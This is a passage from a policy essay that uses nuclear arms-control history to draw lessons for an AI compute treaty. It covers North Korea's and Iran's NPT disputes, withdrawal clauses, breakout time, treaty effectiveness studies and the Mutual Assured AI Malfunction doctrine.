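After the IAEA found North Korea's plutonium declaration false and asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked it in May to reconsider. China opposed sanctions and abstained even from the vote on that request. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of the notice period left.

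The following spring, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, which made it much harder to determine how much plutonium the country had produced earlier. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and studied an attack on the reactor, but a war would have put Seoul under artillery fire. Instead, the two governments agreed in October 1994 that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

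The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. According to Finke, it blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. The Board reported it to the Security Council again, and the Council took no action. North Korea extracted plutonium from the stored fuel rods and exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later.

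Inspectors had detected the false declaration 14 years before the test. Their findings helped bring about the 1994 deal, which kept the known plutonium plants idle for longer than any Security Council resolution did. But North Korea complied in return for payments, and when these stopped, nobody was willing to force it to comply. Many governments still refuse to recognise its withdrawal, but their refusal has made no visible difference to its arsenal. The monitoring of sanctions has also weakened since March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that reported on violations (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

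### Iran and the sanctions that returned automatically

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors then found that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, but it later resumed, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. That December, more than four years after the disclosures, all five permanent members voted for the first sanctions.

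Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while under sanctions, but the sanctions also gave it a reason to bargain. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted closer inspection, a 3.67% limit on enrichment and a cap on its uranium stock, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions.

The negotiators also found a way around the veto, which they called "snapback". According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, if any participant complained of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member friendly to Iran therefore could not block their return, though it could still veto new sanctions.

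The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. The deal's snapback mechanism could only restore UN sanctions on Iran, so it gave Iran no remedy when the United States reimposed its own. A country that accepts inspections risks the other side withdrawing the benefits it promised in return, and inspections cannot reduce that risk.

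Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and by their account the UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September. Russia and China say the sanctions did not return and have treated them as void. A year later, the committee that should oversee the sanctions had still not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the committee's expert panel, which eleven members had supported. Under snapback, no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions, but each could still veto measures to carry them out.

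### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, citing years of poor cooperation over nuclear traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026, one day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near the bombed sites, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The timing has given Iran its main argument against letting inspectors back. It does not prove that the Board's finding or the later report caused an attack, since campaigns of this size take months to prepare.

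Before June 2025 IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. Between the two wars they returned to most of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Fighting broke out again soon afterwards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by the autumn inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power station, which they visited in September.

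On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight countries abstained. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China could veto any action. Both were willing to vote for sanctions in 2006 under the same procedure, but relations among the permanent members have since changed.

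The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not locate or verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is why officials speak of material for ten bombs. The agency could not rule out that some of it had gone to a weapons programme, but it did not find that Iran had built a weapon.

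A week later, at the IAEA Board, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). American diplomats point out that IAEA inspectors have kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse war. The comparison is not exact, because Ukraine wants the inspectors there and does not suspect them of helping to choose targets.

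Iran was still a member of the NPT at the end of November. Legislators introduced a withdrawal bill in March and another after the September referral. The first included a complaint that membership had not protected the country from attack, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. A foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said in November that Iran had not decided to leave and would meet its obligations while it was a member, the Russian magazine Profil reported in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны* (2026). Iran was already failing to meet its obligation on inspections. Formal membership still matters a little, because announcing an exit would send a public signal that other governments could not ignore, and might bring another attack.

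The strikes enforced the agreement when the Security Council would not, and they may have destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. They also ended the best source of information about what remained, a loss that any government enforcing an agreement by bombing has to expect.

### The right to leave

Both treaties let members withdraw, but on different terms, as the table shows. A state leaving the NPT must give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it decides for itself whether the "extraordinary events" it cites justify leaving.

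| Treaty | Notice | Must a state give reasons? | Who has used the clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | Yes | North Korea |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | One year | No | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | Yes | United States, in 2002 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, ending no earlier than December 1936 | No | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
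| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year, longer if the state is at war | Yes | Nobody |

Governments want a withdrawal clause before they join a treaty because they can't foresee what burdens it will impose. In 1968, Japan and West Germany could not be sure that American protection would last as long as their commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. Omitting the withdrawal clause would have made that commitment firmer on paper. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. But some governments would then have refused to join, and others might have violated the treaty in secret instead of leaving it openly.

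The NPT's withdrawal clause allows a member to build up a civilian nuclear industry under inspection and then leave, keeping the plants and the trained staff. Its safeguards agreement normally lapses when it withdraws. North Korea's first bombs used material from fuel it had irradiated while still a member. Two measures address this problem, though both still need someone to enforce them. Some suppliers' contracts now require a departing state to return what it bought, and the Security Council declared in 2009 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left.

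The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, keeps a member bound if it is fighting a war when its withdrawal notice expires. A similar rule in the NPT would stop Iran from leaving now. But few governments that expected to be attacked would accept such a rule, because it would bind them when they had the strongest case for leaving.

### Breakout time

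The danger of a withdrawal depends on breakout time, the time a party needs to gain the forbidden capability once it stops complying. For a uranium bomb, analysts usually count only the time needed to enrich enough material, because the device is built in small workshops that are hard to find.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. The 2015 agreement let Iran run 5,060 old centrifuges, which would need about 14 months if each performs 0.9 units a year. Starting from 60% enriched uranium takes only about 62 units, which the same machines could do in five days. This assumes the waste is still 20% enriched, which uses more of the stock but saves time. Nearly all the work is in the early stages, so a country that accumulates 60% enriched uranium can be days from having bomb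 material.

The agreement's designers wanted a breakout time of about a year, so that other governments would have time to detect a violation, debate it and respond. They achieved this by limiting centrifuges and the uranium stockpile as well as the level of enrichment.

In AI, the counterpart of the centrifuges is the stock of chips a country already uses for permitted work. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s, so the breakout time in days is roughly 2.9 million divided by the number of chips.

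| Chips already in the country's data centres | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days |
| 3 million | 1 day | 10 days |

These are minimum times, because a developer would also have to connect the chips beforehand and refine and test the model afterwards, and a single run might not be able to use three million chips efficiently. But a company could lawfully do much of the preparation, such as writing the code, collecting the data and doing trial runs on small models, while its government was still complying with the treaty.

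A treaty that capped training runs but let data centres grow would resemble a nuclear deal that capped enrichment at 3.67% but let Iran build as many centrifuges as it liked. Members could comply fully while breakout time shrank every year. To prevent this, negotiators would have to limit the chips or put them under joint control. Finke cites proposals under which members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt a training run by withholding its key. Nobody has built such a system on a large scale, and Finke's own analysis assumes that members cannot halt one another's training runs.

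Institutions are slow by comparison. The Board made its finding on Iran in June 2025 and its referral 15 months later, in September 2026. In that time, a country with a million chips could have completed the smaller run in the table about 150 times.

### A four-month notice for AI

Finke asks how an agreement to limit AI should end. He surveys eight arms control and environmental cases, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and finds that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. The agreements instead set a duration in years or include rules for a dissatisfied member to leave. Drafters of an AI agreement would have little precedent to follow if they wanted the limits to end once AI was safe enough.

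He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members can resume their own development before a country outside the agreement catches up. He bases this on how long such a country, once it had enough chips to train at the agreed limit, would need to build a data centre for them. The fastest completed frontier facility took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites.

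This reasoning sets a maximum notice period, because a longer one would bind members while the outsider overtook them. By this test, the Outer Space Treaty's one-year notice would be too long. But a member that leaves in order to race already has its data centres, so construction time does not slow it down. Its rivals therefore need a minimum notice period, long enough to find out what it is doing and prepare a response. If it ignored the notice period and started training at once, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in four months with a million chips.

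The risk posed by a four-month notice period depends on the gap between American and Chinese models. Finke uses an estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If China gave notice soon after an agreement began and started racing the same day, at the past pace it would still be about three months short of the American level when the notice expired. The American lead would shrink under the agreement, because a cap holds the leader back while the follower keeps improving towards it. Some months in, the two countries might be level, and a party that cheated during its notice period could take the lead.

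If the United States left instead, China would get four months' warning of a race that it would begin seven months behind. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask for a longer notice period than Finke recommends, and for inspections to continue until it ended. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined, because his main reason for the clause depends on some countries remaining outside the treaty. But governments would still want a way out, and in the 1960s they wanted one strongly enough to put a withdrawal clause in both treaties.

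Finke compares seven approaches to relaxing the limits by how well each tracks the real danger, how easily members can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether it has worked before. None does well on all four criteria. An expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. If relaxation required a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted the limits to continue could stage an incident. He thinks progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the danger best, though it has little precedent in earlier treaties.

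He would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Because the agreement would end by default, a government that wanted to return to racing would only have to reject every proposal until the five years ran out. Keeping the limits in place until members voted to lift them would solve this problem, but it would also make the agreement harder to join.

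### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on threats instead. This would require no treaty, and a veto in the UN Security Council could not block it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. The prospect of sabotage would deter any state from trying. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

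The sabotage doctrine's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it works more like the attacks on Iran's nuclear program. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while the sabotage doctrine requires a government to strike first, based on an estimate of what a rival's computers are about to produce.

David Abecassis of MIRI, who worked with Scher on drafting the treaty, doubts that governments could make such an estimate in time. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that the doctrine needs clearer and earlier red lines because AI that speeds up its own development might advance too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the doctrine in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Its supporters can argue that Cold War deterrence also worked with unclear red lines, and that large AI projects are hard to hide from foreign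 intelligence. Unclear red lines may well make a cautious rival more cautious, but they also make a government more likely to attack a harmless project.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them. If a new data centre takes as little as four months to build, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly. Copies of the model's weights could also survive elsewhere. A defender of the doctrine can reply that repeated delay is enough, since few governments would keep paying for a project that never finishes.

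The risk of escalation is harder to answer. Suppose a government would lose 10 if its rival won the race and 100 if there were a war, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival from winning. The attack gains 5 on average, so it is worth making only if the chance that it starts a war is below 5%. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could, so each might reasonably doubt that the other would bomb its data centres. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, so the threat of them is more credible, but they are also less certain to work.

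Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that inspections could make deterrence more stable. Iran's experience since June 2025 suggests that inspections and deterrence are difficult to combine. If a government thinks its rival will use inspectors' reports to decide when and where to strike, it will keep the inspectors out, and the rival will then have to judge the danger from intelligence alone.

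## How much of the restraint the treaties caused

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. The difference doesn't show how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the NPT, although the treaty's supporters often treat it as the treaty's achievement. Other pressures also discouraged countries from building the bomb, and many didn't much want one.

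### What Kennedy's warning measured

Asked about the stalled test ban talks, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that the bomb would spread "unless we are successful". He wanted the warning to help prevent that spread, so the fact that fewer countries have the bomb today than he warned of doesn't show that he misjudged the danger.

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reprints the main table from McNamara's secret study on which Kennedy based his forecast. McNamara rated 19 countries' motivation to acquire nuclear weapons. He rated it high only in China and in France, which already had the bomb, and low or very low in ten countries. Kennedy's figure therefore seems to have reflected how many countries could build a bomb more than how many wanted to.

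Three months later, American intelligence agencies gave a calmer forecast in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They thought eight more countries could build nuclear weapons within ten years, but expected no widespread proliferation. They believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try. Ten years later, China and Israel were the only new nuclear powers.

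The agencies made this forecast five years before the NPT opened for signature, and they doubted that the Soviet Union would accept such a treaty on reasonable terms. The forecast therefore roughly reflects what they expected without one. The outlook worsened after India's test in 1974. Within a year the CIA listed ten potential nuclear powers, according to Asterisk, yet only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build weapons. If the treaty prevented many countries from getting the bomb, it probably did so mostly after 1974.

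### Who joins a treaty

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members doesn't show how much restraint the treaty caused, because countries choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb have the least reason to refuse. Suppose 100 countries join a treaty against nuclear weapons and ten stay out, and five members and five non-members then try to build a bomb. That is 5% of members and 50% of non-members. If the treaty caused the whole difference, it cut the chance by nine-tenths. The table shows two histories that would produce the same figures.

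| What would have happened without the treaty | Members seeking a bomb, out of 100 | Non-members seeking a bomb, out of 10 | Programmes the treaty prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries that joined mostly had no interest in a bomb | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Members and non-members were equally interested | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Statisticians call this a selection problem. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, explains that nobody can observe which members gave something up. Some joined because the treaty required them to give up nothing. Others wanted a bomb but joined under pressure, and a few joined under one government and regretted it under the next. All of them had reason to claim that they had never been interested in a bomb.

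The eight countries that McNamara thought might have the bomb by 1973 show how the problem looks in practice.

| Country | First weapon or test | Joined the NPT | American defence treaty in the 1970s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1964 | 1992 | No |
| Israel | About 1967 | Never | No |
| India | 1974 | Never | No |
| South Africa | About 1980 | 1991 | No |
| Sweden | None | 1970 | No |
| Australia | None | 1973 | Yes |
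| West Germany | None | 1975 | Yes |
| Japan | None | 1976 | Yes |

China, Israel, India and South Africa built nuclear weapons while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Australia, West Germany, Japan and Sweden joined in the 1970s and never built any. But China and Israel had the bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and Australia, West Germany and Japan had American protection, which could also explain their restraint. That leaves India, South Africa and Sweden, which are too few to separate the treaty's effect from that of other differences between them.

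### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection. Using data with one observation per country per year, they built a statistical model of how likely each country was to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then compared members with non-members whose estimated likelihood was very similar. If the model captures how much a government wants a bomb, any remaining difference in behaviour is more likely to come from the treaty.

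They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14%, so membership was associated with a nearly sixfold reduction. These percentages come from a matched sample and do not describe a typical country. If 100 countries outside the treaty each had a 6.65% chance of starting a programme, six or seven would start one every year. But nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of a political scientist who studies sanctions.

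Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model can't measure everything that makes a government want a bomb. Suppose a country with a hidden interest has a 12% chance of pursuing one in a given year, and a country without any interest has a 1% chance. For hidden interest to explain the whole gap between non-members and members, about half of the non-members and barely 1% of the members would need to have it, a difference that would be hard to miss. But if the shares were 30% and 10%, hidden interest alone would make non-members twice as likely to pursue a bomb (4.3% versus 2.1%), and the treaty would account for roughly a threefold reduction.

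Their own checks found that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but a smaller one could still shrink it considerably. The data are also uncertain. Governments hide when their programmes start and end, and so few countries have built a bomb that recoding one or two cases can change a study's findings. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

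CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The study makes it likely that NPT membership reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but it is a poor guide to the size of the reduction.

### American protection and pressure

The historian Francis Gavin gives much of the credit for nuclear restraint to what he calls American "strategies of inhibition". Bell (2023) lists the main tools: alliances around the world, arms sales, American troops and nuclear weapons stationed abroad, and economic sanctions. American protection reduced an ally's need for a bomb, and the threat of losing that protection gave Washington leverage.

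South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence for this view, because both faced dangerous neighbours and secretly worked towards a bomb. The NPT did not stop them, although Taiwan had been a member since 1970 and South Korea ratified it in 1975, while its programme was under way. The United States pressed both to give up their plans around the mid-1970s. It made Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. Brown University attributes both countries' restraint to their reluctance to damage relations with Washington.

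In Taiwan and South Korea, American pressure succeeded where signing the treaty had failed, but this doesn't show that the treaty was irrelevant. Both governments had accepted a rule that the United States could ask them to obey. Without that rule, the United States would have had to explain why some of its friends could have the bomb and others couldn't.

### The threat of sanctions

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Congress made the threat credible with new laws in the late 1970s. After that, governments that depended on the United States could foresee the harm sanctions would do and did not start a programme. Only isolated governments with less to lose went ahead. Miller says sanctions have a poor reputation because people look only at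 the countries on which the United States actually imposed them.

Suppose 20 countries are tempted to build a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade or protection and give up the idea because they expect sanctions. Five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. An observer who counted only the sanctions imposed would record one success in five, although the threat and use of sanctions had restrained 16 of the 20 countries. Selection can thus make a treaty look more effective than it was and sanctions look less effective.

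Miller concluded from data for 1950 to 2000 that the threat of sanctions explained most of the decline in new nuclear weapons programmes. Only a couple of countries have started one since 1980. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that sanctions can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the threat of sanctions, as he thinks Taiwan did.

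In *Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly find Miller's case for sanctions convincing. Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, takes it to imply that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without American policy. But Julia Macdonald points out that exporters tightened their controls while Congress was passing its laws, so the effects are hard to separate. Treaty membership was also growing quickly, reaching 91 countries by 1975. Coe and Vaynman had argued that the superpowers colluded, and Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part in making American pressure work.

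The threat of sanctions also depends on a country expecting relief if it complies, because a government that expects sanctions whatever it does has no reason to give up a bomb to avoid them. The American think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes.

### Cost and lack of interest

In 1963 the CIA and its partner agencies estimated that a minimal programme, able to produce one or two weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. West Germany had already spent more than twice that on civilian nuclear work. A force that could threaten the Soviet Union was much more expensive. France had spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme by the end of 1962, most of it for military purposes, and still had to pay for most of its bombers and submarines. The agencies expected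 such costs to deter most European countries, which would gain little from a few crude bombs. But cost can't fully explain which countries built nuclear weapons, since Pakistan and North Korea later did so despite being much poorer than West Germany.

Canada is the clearest case of a country that didn't want nuclear weapons. The agencies thought it could test one within a year or two of deciding to, sooner than any other country they examined except possibly China, but all its political parties opposed the idea. Lavoy reports that in 1985 American intelligence analysts looked back at the earlier alarm and concluded that the incentives to build nuclear weapons had "not been as strong as once thought". They also credited the system of treaties and export controls that the superpowers jointly led.

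However, a country's interest in a bomb can depend on what other countries do. McNamara noted that Japan's and India's motivation depended on China. The intelligence agencies thought Sweden's decision would depend largely on how far nuclear weapons spread elsewhere. If a treaty reassures a country that its neighbours won't acquire nuclear weapons, the country may lose interest in having them. A historian would then find no programme and no obvious pressure, and might wrongly conclude that the treaty had done nothing. The agencies expected a treaty to work partly in this way. They predicted that it would strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb and discourage even some countries that didn't sign.

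The promise of disarmament may have mattered less than many people expected. The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, which Roswell Gilpatric's committee wrote for Lyndon Johnson, said other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, but most countries still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

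### Whether the space treaty prevented anything

The Outer Space Treaty can't be tested in the same way, because nearly every country able to launch satellites belongs to it, which leaves too few non-members to compare. The best evidence is what governments wanted before they agreed to its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and it suggests the ban prevented little at first. When a reporter asked in March 1963 how the United States would respond if the Soviet Union put a nuclear weapon in space, Kennedy answered that Soviet missiles could already reach the country.

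The ban did rule out the small orbital weapons for which the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had sought an exemption. No evidence shows that the United States would have built them, so this suggests that the ban had some effect but not a large one. The Soviet Union also tested its fractional orbital missile without nuclear warheads, but countries have practical reasons not to put live warheads on test flights, so the treaty may not be why.

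The real test of a ban comes when a government has something to gain by breaking it. If Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, as the United States alleges, and never puts it in orbit, that will be stronger evidence that the Outer Space Treaty restrained a government than anything from the treaty's first fifty years. Even then, Russia might have held back because detonating the weapon would also destroy its own satellites and China's.

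### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly a ban without inspectors can fail. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention, like the Outer Space Treaty, was easy for the United States to accept. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

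The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work was done in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and without a right to inspect the plant nobody could prove otherwise. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

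An absence of proven violations is a good sign only if someone could have found violations. This applies to the convention as it does to the small promises of the 1960s. Anyone who judged the convention in 1978 by the number of proven violations would have called it a success, whether or not violations could have been found.

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the Biological Weapons Convention had much the same means of enforcement, so something else must explain most of the difference in their results. Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons more than they wanted bombs in orbit, and they could hide a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine factory. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. There were no inspectors to show him otherwise, so American restraint did nothing to encourage Soviet restraint. Moscow also faced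 few consequences for cheating, even after the accusations over Sverdlovsk, because the United States did not restart its own programme.

### What a few successes can support

People looking for precedents for an AI treaty tend to choose treaties that lasted. Suppose rivals have tried to limit a dangerous technology 20 times and succeeded three times. Someone who studied only the three successes might learn what they had in common, but not that the success rate was 15% or whether the failures had the same features. For example, the Baruch Plan, like the NPT, provided for inspectors and offered peaceful nuclear energy, but it failed.

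The NPT and the Outer Space Treaty therefore show that rivals can agree on limits, but they provide little evidence of how likely an AI agreement is to work. They also depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb had little interest in having it, while the American and Chinese governments both want better AI. Most of the evidence about pressure concerns countries that relied on a superpower. It can help in judging whether Washington and Beijing could together restrain a third country's AI programme, perhaps by withholding chips. It is much less relevant to whether they could restrain each other, since neither relies on the other for protection and China is trying to rely less on American chips.

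### How a treaty helps other pressures work

The treaties still had some value, even if alliances and sanctions caused most of the restraint. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the case that a treaty makes cheating riskier by giving governments better information about one another. Under the NPT, a new leader who wants a bomb has to deceive inspectors or expel them, and expelling them warns other governments. No country has completed a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's safeguards, though North Korea separated some of its plutonium while it was a member.

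A government might value a bomb at 6 and expect to lose 10 from sanctions if others discover the programme. Without the treaty's inspectors, the chance of discovery is 40%, so the expected loss is 4 and building the bomb is worthwhile. With inspectors, the chance rises to 70% and the expected loss to 7, so the government doesn't build it. Although the sanctions supply all of the punishment, they are not enough to deter the government without the treaty. The treaty would not deter it without sanctions either, because discovery would then bring no loss. Removing either would remove all of the restraint, so it makes no sense to assign each a share of it.

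An AI agreement between the United States and China would need its own way to punish cheating. Most likely, if either country cheated, the other would abandon the limits too. That threat could deter cheating only if each country could detect a violation before falling too far behind, and if each believed the other would respond.
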